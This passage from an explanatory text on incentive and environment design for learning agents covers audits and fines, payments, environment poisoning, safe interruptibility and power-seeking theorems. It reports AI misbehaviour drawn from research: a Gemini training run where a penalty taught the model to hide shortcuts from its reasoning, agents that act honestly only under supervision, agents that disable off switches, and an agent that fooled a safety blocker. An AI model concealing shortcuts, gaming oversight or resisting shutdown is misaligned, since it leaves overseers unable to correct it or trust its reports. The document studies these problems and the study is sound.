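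P(audit) · (r_A − r_M) − Ω

where r_A is its reward for an answer that passes, r_M is its reward if an audit exposes misbehaviour, and Ω is what it gains from misbehaving. The solver should behave when this is positive. For the robot, r_A − r_M is the fine c, P(audit) is q, and Ω is 0.10 on the dry bridge or 0.19 when p is 0.15, so the formula gives the same condition as before.

The auditor's incentive to check is

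r_catch − r_audit − h · (r_catch + r_fp)

where h is the share of honest answers, r_catch is the reward for catching a bad one, r_audit is the cost of a check, and r_fp is the penalty for a false alarm. The incentive falls as h rises, because there is less to catch. Suppose the three rewards and costs are 1, 0.1 and 0.2. Checking then stops paying once more than 75% of answers are honest. If the auditor stops checking, the solver has nothing to fear and misbehaves again.

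The two incentives balance when 75% of answers are honest and the audit rate is Ω/(r_A − r_M). With a fine of 2, that rate is 5% on the dry bridge and 9.5% when p is 0.15. Doubling the fine halves the audit rate but leaves honesty at 75%, because honesty at this balance depends only on the auditor's payments. To reach 95% honesty, the designer would have to raise the reward for a catch from 1 to 5.8.

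Agarwal and colleagues point out that learning agents may never settle at this balance, because each agent's environment keeps changing as the other learns. They therefore use a third program, a controller, that keeps adjusting the rewards.

They tested this with two copies of a small coding model, Qwen2.5-Coder 7B. The solver wrote a Python program or declined to answer. The auditor then either wrote a test that it predicted the program would fail or accepted the program. After each of 80 training rounds, the controller scored the results and chose one of eight sets of rewards for the next round. It scored correct, unflagged programs highest and errors that the auditor missed lowest. The researchers measured how often the solver submitted an incorrect program.

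| Training method | Incorrect programs, as a share of all responses |
|---|---|
| Before training with the controller | 61.9% |
| After training with the controller | 28.6% |
| Fixed rewards for correct or incorrect answers | 60.8% |
| Fixed, more detailed rewards | 59.8% |
| Solver trained alone | 62.2% |

The solver improved partly by declining to answer, and the improvement carried over imperfectly to a different set of 400 programming tasks. There the solver submitted incorrect programs on 57% of tasks, compared with 84% under the fixed rewards for correctness. But it declined so often that it solved fewer tasks, and it scored worse than the original model by the designers' own measure. Agarwal and colleagues attribute this to the new mix of difficulty, which called for a different balance between answering and declining than the one the solver had learned. They ran each method only once,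 so the experiment is weak evidence about how reliably a controller finds good rewards.

### Penalties that teach concealment

Agents can often misbehave in several ways, some easier to detect than others, and a penalty may then push the agent toward the one that is hardest to detect. Suppose the robot keeps written notes, and audits catch half of the false entries it mentions in them but only 2% of the ones it leaves out. With a fine of 3, a false entry that the robot mentions is worth −0.50, while an unmentioned one is worth 0.94, more than the 0.90 from crossing the dry bridge. The designer would stop seeing false entries mentioned in the notes and might conclude that the fine was working.

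*Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a similar case at Google, in which a penalty for taking shortcuts accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning during a training run. *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes the details from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). Over the course of training, words related to shortcuts became 61% less frequent in the reasoning, but features of the solutions that indicate shortcuts became 26% more common. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

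The 61% counts words, so it exaggerates how much disclosure fell. The model still mentioned 63.6% of its shortcuts at the end, down from 88.8%. In a comparable run where the penalty could not affect the reasoning, the model kept mentioning shortcuts at roughly the same rate. This is good evidence that the penalty caused the concealment, although the run was small and not part of any released model. Dragan and Popa cite the episode as an example of why Google doesn't penalise what its models write in their reasoning.

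Leaving the reasoning alone preserves a useful source of evidence, but it doesn't remove the incentive to take shortcuts. Penalising the shortcuts has the same weakness as penalising the reasoning, because monitors miss some of them. *Reducing Reward Hacking by Localizing Bad Behavior Instead of Penalizing It* (Hu, Ward and colleagues, 2026) proposes an alternative. When a monitor detects a shortcut, the method confines what the model learns from it to a separate set of parameters, which the developers delete after training. The model therefore gains nothing by switching to shortcuts the monitor misses. In the paper's experiments, deleting these parameters could also prevent shortcuts the monitor couldn't detect, while the model still learned the intended task. The experiments used only small models and simple monitors.

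### Tasks that compete for effort

An agent can also neglect part of its job without breaking any rule. In a 1991 paper on multitask work, the economists Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom analysed jobs in which the employer can measure some tasks but not others. If the tasks compete for time or attention, strong bonuses for the measured tasks draw effort away from the rest, so the best bonus may be small or zero. Wu and colleagues give the example of students whose grade depends only on the final exam, who may skip classes and homework and cram the night before.

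A change in dynamics can make two tasks compete for an agent's time when they didn't before. Suppose a courier has an eight-hour shift and earns a bonus for each delivery. The day's parcels take six hours, and the courier spends the other two inspecting a bridge. Nobody can check whether the inspections are done, but the courier doesn't mind doing them. Ice then makes each delivery take a third longer. The same parcels now fill all eight hours, so the courier stops inspecting the bridge when the ice has made it dangerous.

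Holmström and Milgrom's remedies include weakening bonuses and giving the measurable and unmeasurable tasks to different people. An inspector who makes no deliveries loses no bonus by inspecting. These remedies rely on employees doing some useful work without a specific payment for it. A robot with no reward for inspections has no reason to inspect even in its spare time, so its designer would need to reward some measurable result of inspections, such as fewer falls.

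### Gaps in the contract

Even if the employer can measure everything that currently matters, a contract can't list everything that might matter later. Economists call such a contract incomplete. *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (Dylan Hadfield-Menell and Gillian Hadfield, 2019) compares a misspecified reward to an incomplete contract, since in both cases the designer couldn't foresee or describe every situation.

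Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield give the example of a worker whose job is to carry boxes across a room. If someone puts a vase in the way, a human worker will walk around it even though the contract doesn't mention vases, because the worker also relies on laws, customs and a sense of what the employer would want. A robot rewarded only for moving boxes has no such guidance and may knock the vase over. They conclude that AI systems will need some way to draw on the same shared norms.

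Gaps of this kind can stay hidden until the dynamics change. Nobody wrote a rule against false log entries when the robot couldn't make them. A general rule such as "do what the employer would want" covers far more new situations than a list of prohibitions, but a reward can't enforce either if nobody can detect a breach. People keep to the unwritten terms of a contract partly out of conscience and partly because others may find out. If an agent's breaches can't be detected, the designer has to rely on whatever norms it has already learnt.

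### Payments that work in unknown circumstances

Robust mechanism design is the search for rules that work reasonably well even when the designer knows little about the participants' circumstances. In one well-studied model, an employer knows one action an agent can take but suspects that others exist, and wants a payment scheme that guarantees a good result whatever those others are.

Suppose the known action costs the agent 25 in effort and produces an output worth 200 half the time and nothing otherwise, for an average of 100. The employer could pay a bonus of 60 whenever there is any output. The agent would then expect to gain 30 − 25 = 5 from the known action, and the employer would keep 70 on average. But if the agent can also produce an output worth 1 with no effort, it will do that instead, gaining 60 while the employer loses 59.

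Now suppose the employer instead pays the agent half of the output. The known action gives the agent 50 − 25 = 25, so the agent will switch to an unknown action only if that also gives it at least 25. Since the cost of effort can't be negative, the agent's half of the output must then be worth at least 25. The employer receives the other half, so it also gets at least 25 on average, whatever new actions the agent discovers.

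In general, if the known action has a cost of k and an average output of E, and the agent's share is α, the employer is sure of at least

(1 − α)(E − k/α)

provided that E is greater than k/α. This guarantee is largest when α is √(k/E), which is one half in the example. Economists have proved that no other payment scheme gives the employer a better guarantee in this model. The guarantee has a price, because the employer keeps only 50 from the known action instead of 70.

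Like a log entry, "any output" reliably indicated success only until the agent found another way to produce it. Paying the agent a share of the output avoids this problem, as long as the agent can't fake the measurement.

### Adding to an agent's own rewards

Sometimes the designer can see what the agent does but can't replace its rewards. Suppose the couriers are independent, with the same rewards as the robot, and the town wants them to stop using the bridge because their vehicles are wearing it out. The town can pay them to take the road, but its budget is limited. Zhang and Parkes named this kind of problem "policy teaching" in 2008.

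Savas, Gupta and colleagues (2019), in *Incentive Design for Temporal Logic Objectives*, show that the smallest payment that will induce a single action is the difference in value between the agent's best action and the one the designer wants, plus an arbitrarily small amount to break the tie. With p at 0.05, the bridge is worth 0.90 to a courier and the road 0.81, so the town must pay slightly more than 0.09 for each trip by road. Repairs that reduce p to 0.02 raise the bridge's value to 0.96 and the necessary payment to slightly more than 0.15.

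In a task with several steps, a payment in one state changes the value of earlier choices. Wu and colleagues summarise known results on choosing payments. Linear programming can find payments that get the agent to follow a particular policy, but finding the payments that produce the best result for the designer within a limited budget is NP-hard, although approximate methods exist.

Wu and colleagues also show that the standard solutions are fragile, because they tend to pay only just enough. If the town pays exactly 0.09, couriers are indifferent, and any of them may still choose the bridge. They may also choose it if the town slightly misestimates their rewards or if they are not perfectly rational. In the table, couriers choose each route with a probability proportional to e^(value/0.01). The table also includes the value of p at which a perfectly rational courier would go back to the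 bridge.

| Payment per trip by road | Advantage of the road | Share of couriers who take it | Rational couriers return to the bridge below |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.09 | 0 | 50% | p = 0.050 |
| 0.10 | 0.01 | 73% | p = 0.045 |
| 0.12 | 0.03 | 95% | p = 0.035 |

The robust solution from Wu and colleagues pays more than the minimum, so the desired behaviour keeps a clear advantage. They prove that such a solution exists if an agent that breaks ties in the designer's favour would deliver the best possible result for less than the whole budget. If that result would take the entire budget, nothing is left to break ties, so a town with a budget of exactly 0.09 per trip can't rely on any payment scheme. In simulations that included a defender placing decoys to mislead a network attacker, the robust solution withstood errors better than the standard one in every test. The proofs concern errors about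 the agent rather than the dynamics, but the same margin also protects against small changes in p, as the last column shows.

The designer may not know the agent's rewards. In *On the Complexity of Sequential Incentive Design*, Savas, Gupta and Topcu (2020) assume that the agent is one of several known types, and look for payments that work for every type at the lowest worst-case cost. If one type always demands the highest payment, the designer can pay what that type demands and use linear programming to find the amounts. But there may be no such type. One type of courier may demand more to avoid the bridge while another demands more to drive up a hill, and the designer may want to change later offers as the courier's earlier choices reveal its type. Savas and colleagues prove that no efficient method solves this general problem unless a widely held conjecture in computer science is false.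 They add that uncertainty about the transition probabilities can't make the problem easier.

When several agents respond to one another's choices, the same payments can lead to more than one stable outcome. Najib and Perelli (2024), in *Synthesis of Reward Machines for Multi-Agent Equilibrium Design*, separate two goals for a designer who can change the incentives in a game but not its other rules. An optimistic designer tries to improve the best stable outcome, and a cautious one tries to improve the worst. For example, the road might be quick for a few couriers but slow if everyone uses it. A payment that would move a lone courier to the road could leave some of a group on the bridge, because the road's value to each courier depends on how many others accept the payment.

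## Changing the dynamics instead of the reward

A town that wants to keep couriers off a bridge can either pay them to take the road or block the bridge with a gate. The gate changes what the couriers' actions do without changing their rewards. It also stops couriers who would misjudge the payment or would never hear about it.

### Three changes to the robot's surroundings

Suppose the delivery robot can write to the log and the bridge is icy, with p at 0.15. The robot makes false entries, which earn it a reward of 1 without a delivery. Its designer could remove its write access, salt the bridge to bring p down to 0.05, or fit a sensor at the customer's door that detects parcels.

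| Change | What it alters | Robot's best choice | True value |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Nothing | False entry | 0 |
| Remove write access | Action set | Road | 0.81 |
| Salt the bridge | Transition probabilities | False entry | 0 |
| Add the sensor, keep the reward | What the designer observes | False entry | 0 |
| Add the sensor and reward its signal | What the designer observes, and the reward | Road | 0.81 |
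| Remove write access and salt the bridge | Action set and transition probabilities | Bridge | 0.90 |

Salting the bridge doesn't help on its own, because even a perfectly safe bridge is worth only 1, the same as a false entry. Once the robot has no write access, salting makes it take the bridge instead of the road and raises the true value from 0.81 to 0.90.

The sensor exposes false entries, but it doesn't affect the robot until the designer uses its signal. The designer could reward the signal instead of the log entry, which would change the reward. The designer could also make the log reject any entry without a matching signal. The robot could still send the command, but it would do nothing, so this would change the transitions.

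Removing an action works regardless of the agent's goal or how badly it has learnt. Salting works only if the robot chooses differently in response, so a robot that learnt in winter to always take the road may keep taking it. But a block has to cover every way of doing the same thing, or the agent may look for one that is still available, as the agents that developers blocked on GitHub did.

Some changes improve the outcome without changing behaviour. *Mitigating Negative Side Effects via Environment Shaping* (2021) gives the example of an agent that dirties a rug by pushing a box over it. A suitable change to the room keeps the rug clean under the same policy. This is useful when the agent doesn't know the side effect matters and so can't try to avoid it.

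A change in transitions may also alter the best action in one state but not in another. In *Importance of Environment Design in Reinforcement Learning*, Farsang and Szegletes (2021) study a robot that collects empty cans. When its battery is low, it can recharge, wait or keep searching. Searching then earns 1 if the battery lasts (probability β) and −3 if someone has to rescue the robot. When they varied only the transition probabilities, searching was always best with a full battery. With a low battery, recharging was usually best, but searching was better when β was high enough. If a search with a full battery has a 30% chance of leaving it full, the threshold is a β of about 0.87, according to their equations. A more efficient motor could therefore raise β enough to stop the robot recharging, with no change to its reward.

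### Environment design as a formal problem

In 2009, Zhang, Chen and Parkes, in *A General Approach to Environment Design with One Agent*, set out the general problem of influencing an agent by changing its surroundings. Their formulation has six parts:

- the environment e
- a model of the agent, made up of its preferences and abilities θ and a rule f that gives its possible decisions in any environment
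- the available changes Δ
- an admissibility condition, such as a budget
- a function F that gives the new environment after a change
- a goal function G, which scores the agent's decision and the change together

If the designer knows θ, the problem is to find

max over admissible Δ of [ min over x in f(θ, F(e, Δ)) of G(x, Δ) ]

where x is the agent's decision. The minimum matters when several decisions are equally good for the agent, because the designer then has to assume that it picks the one the designer likes least. For example, a designer who wants the robot on the bridge must bring p strictly below 0.095, since at exactly 0.095 it might take the road.

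Suppose the robot has no write access, p starts at 0.15, and each reduction of 0.01 in p costs 0.01 in salt. The goal is to maximize the true value minus the cost of the salt.

| p after salting | Robot's route | True value | Cost of salt | Goal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.15 | Road | 0.81 | 0 | 0.81 |
| 0.10 | Road | 0.81 | 0.05 | 0.76 |
| 0.05 | Bridge | 0.90 | 0.10 | 0.80 |
| 0.02 | Bridge | 0.96 | 0.13 | 0.83 |

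Adding a little salt is worse than adding none, because the designer pays for the salt and the robot still takes the road. Salting enough to lower p to 0.05 changes the route, but the salt costs slightly more than the new route gains. Salting is worthwhile only if it brings p below 0.04.

When the designer doesn't know θ, Zhang and colleagues have them repeatedly make a change, watch what the agent does, and rule out every θ that doesn't fit. For example, if a courier still takes the road after salting lowers p to 0.08, the courier must dislike a fall at least 1.4 times as much as they value a delivery. If the list of possible θ is finite, the number of rounds is at most the length of the list plus a term that grows logarithmically with the required precision.

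This method assumes that the agent doesn't anticipate later changes. A courier who realises that refusing the bridge brings more salt might refuse even when they would otherwise cross. The method also assumes that the designer can see the agent's decisions, so it doesn't solve the problem of hidden actions. *Generalising Planning Environment Redesign*, a later paper, describes a method that accepts any objective the designer chooses, including making an agent's goal easier to recognise.

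### The cost of steering an agent to a chosen policy

*Policy Teaching via Environment Poisoning* (Rakhsha, Radanovic and colleagues, 2020) compares changing rewards with changing transitions. It studies an attacker who wants an agent to follow a target policy and tries to change as little as possible to avoid detection. The same mathematics applies to a well-meaning designer.

An extended version, *Policy Teaching in Reinforcement Learning via Environment Poisoning Attacks* (2020), allows both kinds of change at once. For each state and action, the cost of a change is

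C_r · |change in reward| + C_p · Σ |change in each transition probability|

where C_r and C_p are prices. The experiments count only the largest of these costs. The target policy must score at least a margin ε above every other policy, and it is enough to check the policies that differ from it in one state. Each transition must also keep at least a small fraction of its old probability. This rules out removing an action altogether, so the results don't cover changes such as taking away write access.

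Changing rewards alone can always make the target policy optimal, and finding the smallest change that does so is a convex problem, which standard software solves quickly. Changing transitions alone sometimes can't make the target policy optimal, for example when every state and action earns the same reward, because all policies are then equally good whatever the transitions are. Finding the smallest change to the transitions is also a non-convex problem in general, so Rakhsha and colleagues only approximate its solution.

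Changing transitions can still be cheaper. Suppose the designer makes an unwanted action less attractive by moving probability x from a next state worth V to the worst state, worth V_min. The action's value falls by γx(V − V_min). The cost is 2x · C_p, because one probability falls by x and another rises by x. Lowering the reward by the same amount would cost C_r · γx(V − V_min). Changing the transition is therefore cheaper when

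γ · C_r · (V − V_min) > 2 · C_p

so it pays when the unwanted action usually leads somewhere much better than the worst state.

Steering an agent this way makes unwanted actions more dangerous. Moving the robot off the bridge would mean raising p from 0.05 to above 0.095, so any robot that still crossed would fall nearly twice as often. An attacker may not care about this, but a designer should include the true reward in the goal, as Zhang and colleagues' formulation allows, and consider improving the road instead.

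Rakhsha and colleagues tested the methods on a chain of states with γ = 0.99, where the target policy was always to move right. A unit change in reward was penalized three times as heavily as a unit change in transition probability.

| What could change | Always possible? | Computing time, 4 states | Computing time, 100 states |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rewards only | Yes | 0.01 s | 0.61 s |
| Transitions only | No | 3.09 s | 127 s |
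| Both | Yes | 8.35 s | 273 s |
| Both, but only for actions outside the target policy | Yes | 0.06 s | 1.27 s |

With four states, changing transitions alone no longer worked once the required margin exceeded 0.75. Changing both rewards and transitions could cost much less than changing either alone. Leaving the target policy's own actions untouched made the problem convex and fast to solve, but the changes cost more. These results don't show whether changing rewards or transitions is cheaper in practice, because the researchers chose the costs. A designer would have to use the real costs of salt, gates and bonuses.

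The comparison also depends on how often the designer has to intervene. Rakhsha and colleagues show that when an agent learns from experience, the designer must apply changes to the target policy's own actions every time the agent takes them. Changes to other actions are needed less and less often as the agent stops trying them. Similarly, a town that subsidises the road pays for every trip, while a town that puts a toll on the bridge rarely has to collect it once drivers stop crossing.

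### Overriding an agent's actions

A supervisor who takes over the controls also changes the results of the agent's choices. *Safely Interruptible Agents* (Orseau and Armstrong, 2016) gives the example of a warehouse robot that earns 0.6 for sorting a box indoors and 1 for carrying one in from outside. It rains half the time, and when it does, a person has to shut the robot down and carry it inside. These interruptions reduce the average reward for a trip outside from 1 to 0.5, if we ignore walking time. The robot therefore has a reason to stay indoors, although its designer still wants the boxes brought in.

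Whether the robot learns to stay indoors depends on how it records the interruption. Suppose an overseer stops half of the delivery robot's bridge crossings before they start, which ends those trips with a reward of 0. At p = 0.05, two robots with the same reward and the same overseer can then learn different behaviour. A robot that records the action it *chose* estimates the bridge's value at 0.45, so it switches to the road. A robot that records the action *carried out* counts the interrupted trips as "stop", so its estimate for the bridge stays at 0.90 and it keeps choosing the bridge.

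Langlois and Everitt (2021), in *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified*, turn this into a general model. They add a function P_A(a | π, s) to the Markov decision process, which gives the probability that action a is carried out in state s when the agent's policy is π. The function can depend on the whole policy, so it covers a supervisor who inspects the agent before letting it act. It also covers faulty motors and self-inflicted damage.

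Many learning rules update the estimate of an action's value towards the reward plus γ times the value of the next state. They differ in how they estimate the value of that next state.

| Learning rule | How it values the next state | Effect of overrides on the learned policy |
|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | By the best action there | None |
| Virtual Sarsa | By an action drawn from the agent's own policy | None |
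| Empirical Sarsa | By the action actually carried out | The agent avoids states where overrides will cost it reward |
| Evolution strategies | Not at all: it compares whole policies by their total reward | The agent avoids such states and also behaves so as not to trigger overrides |

Langlois and Everitt prove that the first two rules converge to a policy that would be optimal if nobody ever intervened, provided the agent keeps trying every action in every state. Empirical Sarsa converges only if its equations have a solution, and sometimes they have none.

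Orseau and Armstrong call an agent safely interruptible if it learns to act as though nobody will interrupt it again. They prove that Q-learning has this property and say that a simple modification can give it to ordinary Sarsa. If operators always stopped the agent at the same point, it would never learn what happens after that point, so the proof lets the probability of interruption approach 1 only gradually.

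They also give a small example of what goes wrong without this property. With γ at 0.5, an agent can earn 1 per step by passing through a state where it may be interrupted, or 0.9 per step by staying away. Without interruptions, the first policy is worth 2 and the second 1.8. If interruptions happen at least half the time, the first is worth at most 1.75, so an agent that takes interruptions into account chooses the second.

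### Experiments with overseers and off switches

Langlois and Everitt tested the four rules on a task with a deliberately flawed reward. The agent chooses between a simulation and the real world, but 10% of the time it gets the other one. In the simulation, doing the task honestly earns 0 and exploiting the flaw earns 1. In the real world, they earn 2 and 3, respectively. Before the agent acts in the real world, a supervisor runs its policy in the simulation. If the policy exploits the flaw there, the supervisor aborts the real task and the agent gets −3.

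All 100 runs of each rule produced the same policy. The average rewards below follow from those policies and the rules of the task.

| Learning rule | Where it chooses to act | Behaviour in the simulation | Intended behaviour in the real world | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning and virtual Sarsa | Real world | Exploits | Exploits | −2.6 |
| Empirical Sarsa | Simulation | Exploits | Exploits | 0.6 |
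| Evolution strategies | Real world | Honest | Exploits | 2.7 |

An agent that was honest everywhere would average a reward of 1.8. Evolution strategies did better by behaving well only where the supervisor was looking. Langlois and Everitt therefore suggest that the agents with the lowest reward may be the most desirable, since they make the flaw in the reward obvious to the supervisor. The supervisor still has to fix it, because these agents get almost nothing done.

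Two further tests used small grid worlds. In one, the agent could disable an off switch before a supervisor used it. In the other, it could drink whisky for a small reward, after which many of its moves became random. Q-learning and virtual Sarsa left the off switch alone but drank the whisky. Empirical Sarsa and evolution strategies avoided the whisky but disabled the switch. (Virtual Sarsa began to disable the switch more often late in training, which the researchers put down to unstable learning.)

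An agent that ignores overrides therefore also ignores damage to itself, which it should avoid. A designer can separate the two cases by recording the agent's chosen action in the whisky test and the action carried out in the off-switch test. Q-learning would then treat drunkenness as part of the dynamics and supervision as external. This works only when the override depends on what the policy does in the current state, so it would fail for the supervisor who runs a simulation first.

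These tests used simple agents in tiny environments. More complex agents may find weaknesses in the supervision. Langlois and Everitt cite a 2018 experiment by Saunders and colleagues in which an agent learned to produce inputs that fooled a program meant to block its dangerous actions.

### Why transitions can favour keeping options open

Disabling an off switch can be optimal for many different rewards, because an agent that has been switched off can't do anything else. Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, prove a general version of this for rewards that depend only on the state. They define an agent's power in a state as its average ability to collect reward from there on, over some distribution of reward functions:

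Power(s) = ((1 − γ)/γ) · average of [ V*(s) − R(s) ]

Here V*(s) is the optimal value and R(s) is the reward for the current state, which the agent can no longer affect. The factor in front converts the total to a reward per step. Suppose each state's reward is an independent random number between 0 and 1. An agent stuck in one state has a power of 1/2. An agent that can choose between two states and stay in either has a power of 2/3, the average of the larger of two such numbers.

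The main results concern which action is optimal. Suppose a left turn leads to one place where the agent must stay, and a right turn lets it choose between two such places. The rewards 0, 1 and 2 can be assigned to the three places in six ways. In four of them the best place is on the right, so an agent that maximises its long-run average reward turns right.

Turner and colleagues take any reward function and consider every way of reassigning its rewards among the states. If the outcomes available after one action include a copy of those available after another, with the states relabelled, then the first action is optimal for at least as many of the reassigned reward functions as the second. They use "most" reward functions in this sense. If being switched off is one of ten states a robot could stay in for good, and all ten have different rewards, staying switched off is best in only a tenth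 of the reassignments.

The theorem applies to optimal agents in finite environments. One version holds for any discount factor but requires the copy to match step by step, a demanding condition. The version that covers shutdown in a wide range of environments assumes that the agent maximises average reward. It compares two sets of final outcomes, and no outcome in either set can share a state with a relevant outcome outside the two sets. Irregular randomness in the environment can also break the symmetry that the theorem requires.

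Greater power doesn't always make an action more likely to be optimal. Turner and colleagues give an example where one action leads to a choice of three final states and another leads to only two of them. With random rewards, the first action gives more power (3/4 against 2/3) but is optimal only a third of the time. When the best final state is one of the two that both actions can lead to, the first action takes a longer route to it.

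A common objection is that designers choose rewards for a purpose rather than at random, and that training rarely finds an optimal policy. Turner and colleagues accept both points and say that their results don't prove that superintelligent AI would seek power. But they reply that designers may still find it hard to write a reward that doesn't encourage harmful power-seeking.

Turner later extended the theorems to a wide range of non-optimal decision procedures that are "retargetable", meaning that changing their parameters can redirect them to other outcomes. Useful training processes often have this property. The extension largely resolves the point about optimality, but it still counts parameter settings and doesn't show which ones training will produce. The theorems are therefore better evidence that avoiding shutdown is a common incentive than that any particular agent will avoid it.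 If the reward and kernel are known, an analyst can use the advantage test to check directly whether avoiding shutdown is optimal.

The result also suggests that making shutdown temporary would help, because shutdown rules out other outcomes only if it is permanent. If the operators always restart the robot and let it continue, it can still reach all the same final states, so an agent that maximises average reward loses nothing by accepting the stop. An agent that discounts future reward still loses something from the delay.

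### Choosing which lever to use

The designer should first test whether the optimal policy has changed, then score the new policy on the true reward. If the policy has changed but its true value is as high as the new conditions allow, as when ice makes the robot switch to the road, the designer should change neither the reward nor the dynamics.

If the change is harmful, the designer should ask whether any reward could correct it. If nobody can detect the false entries, no fine will work, and the designer has to change the action set or the transitions. If audits catch some of them, the designer can use a fine or change the dynamics, and should compare the drawbacks of each and how it could fail. A fine works only if the audits continue and the robot responds to it, while removing write access works only if the robot has no other way to alter the log.

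A restriction can also prevent useful behaviour. Suppose the automatic log is offline for a tenth of trips, and the robot needed write access to record deliveries made during those trips. Without write access, it gets no reward for delivering while the log is down, so it will stay in the depot if driving carries any penalty. At p = 0.15, its average true value then falls from 0.81 to 0.9 × 0.81, or about 0.73. That is still far better than the 0 from constant false entries, but a log that stored the door sensor's signals until it came back online would avoid the loss.

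A gate on the icy bridge doesn't affect the robot's expected return at first, because the robot already prefers the road. After a thaw lowers p to 0.05, the gate reduces expected return by 0.09 per trip. If a landslide then blocks the road, the robot can't deliver at all. Testing the robot's policy with the gate in place won't reveal these losses, since the bridge is no longer among its options. The analyst has to put the missing action back into the model and calculate its value.

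A restriction is also a change in dynamics, so the designer has to repeat the tests after each one. Suppose p is 0.05, the robot still has write access, and audits catch 5% of false entries, with a fine of 3. A false entry is worth 0.85 and the bridge is worth 0.90, so the robot works honestly. The designer then closes the bridge to prevent the remaining falls. The best honest route is now the road, which is worth only 0.81, so the robot goes back to making false entries and the true value drops from 0.90 to 0.
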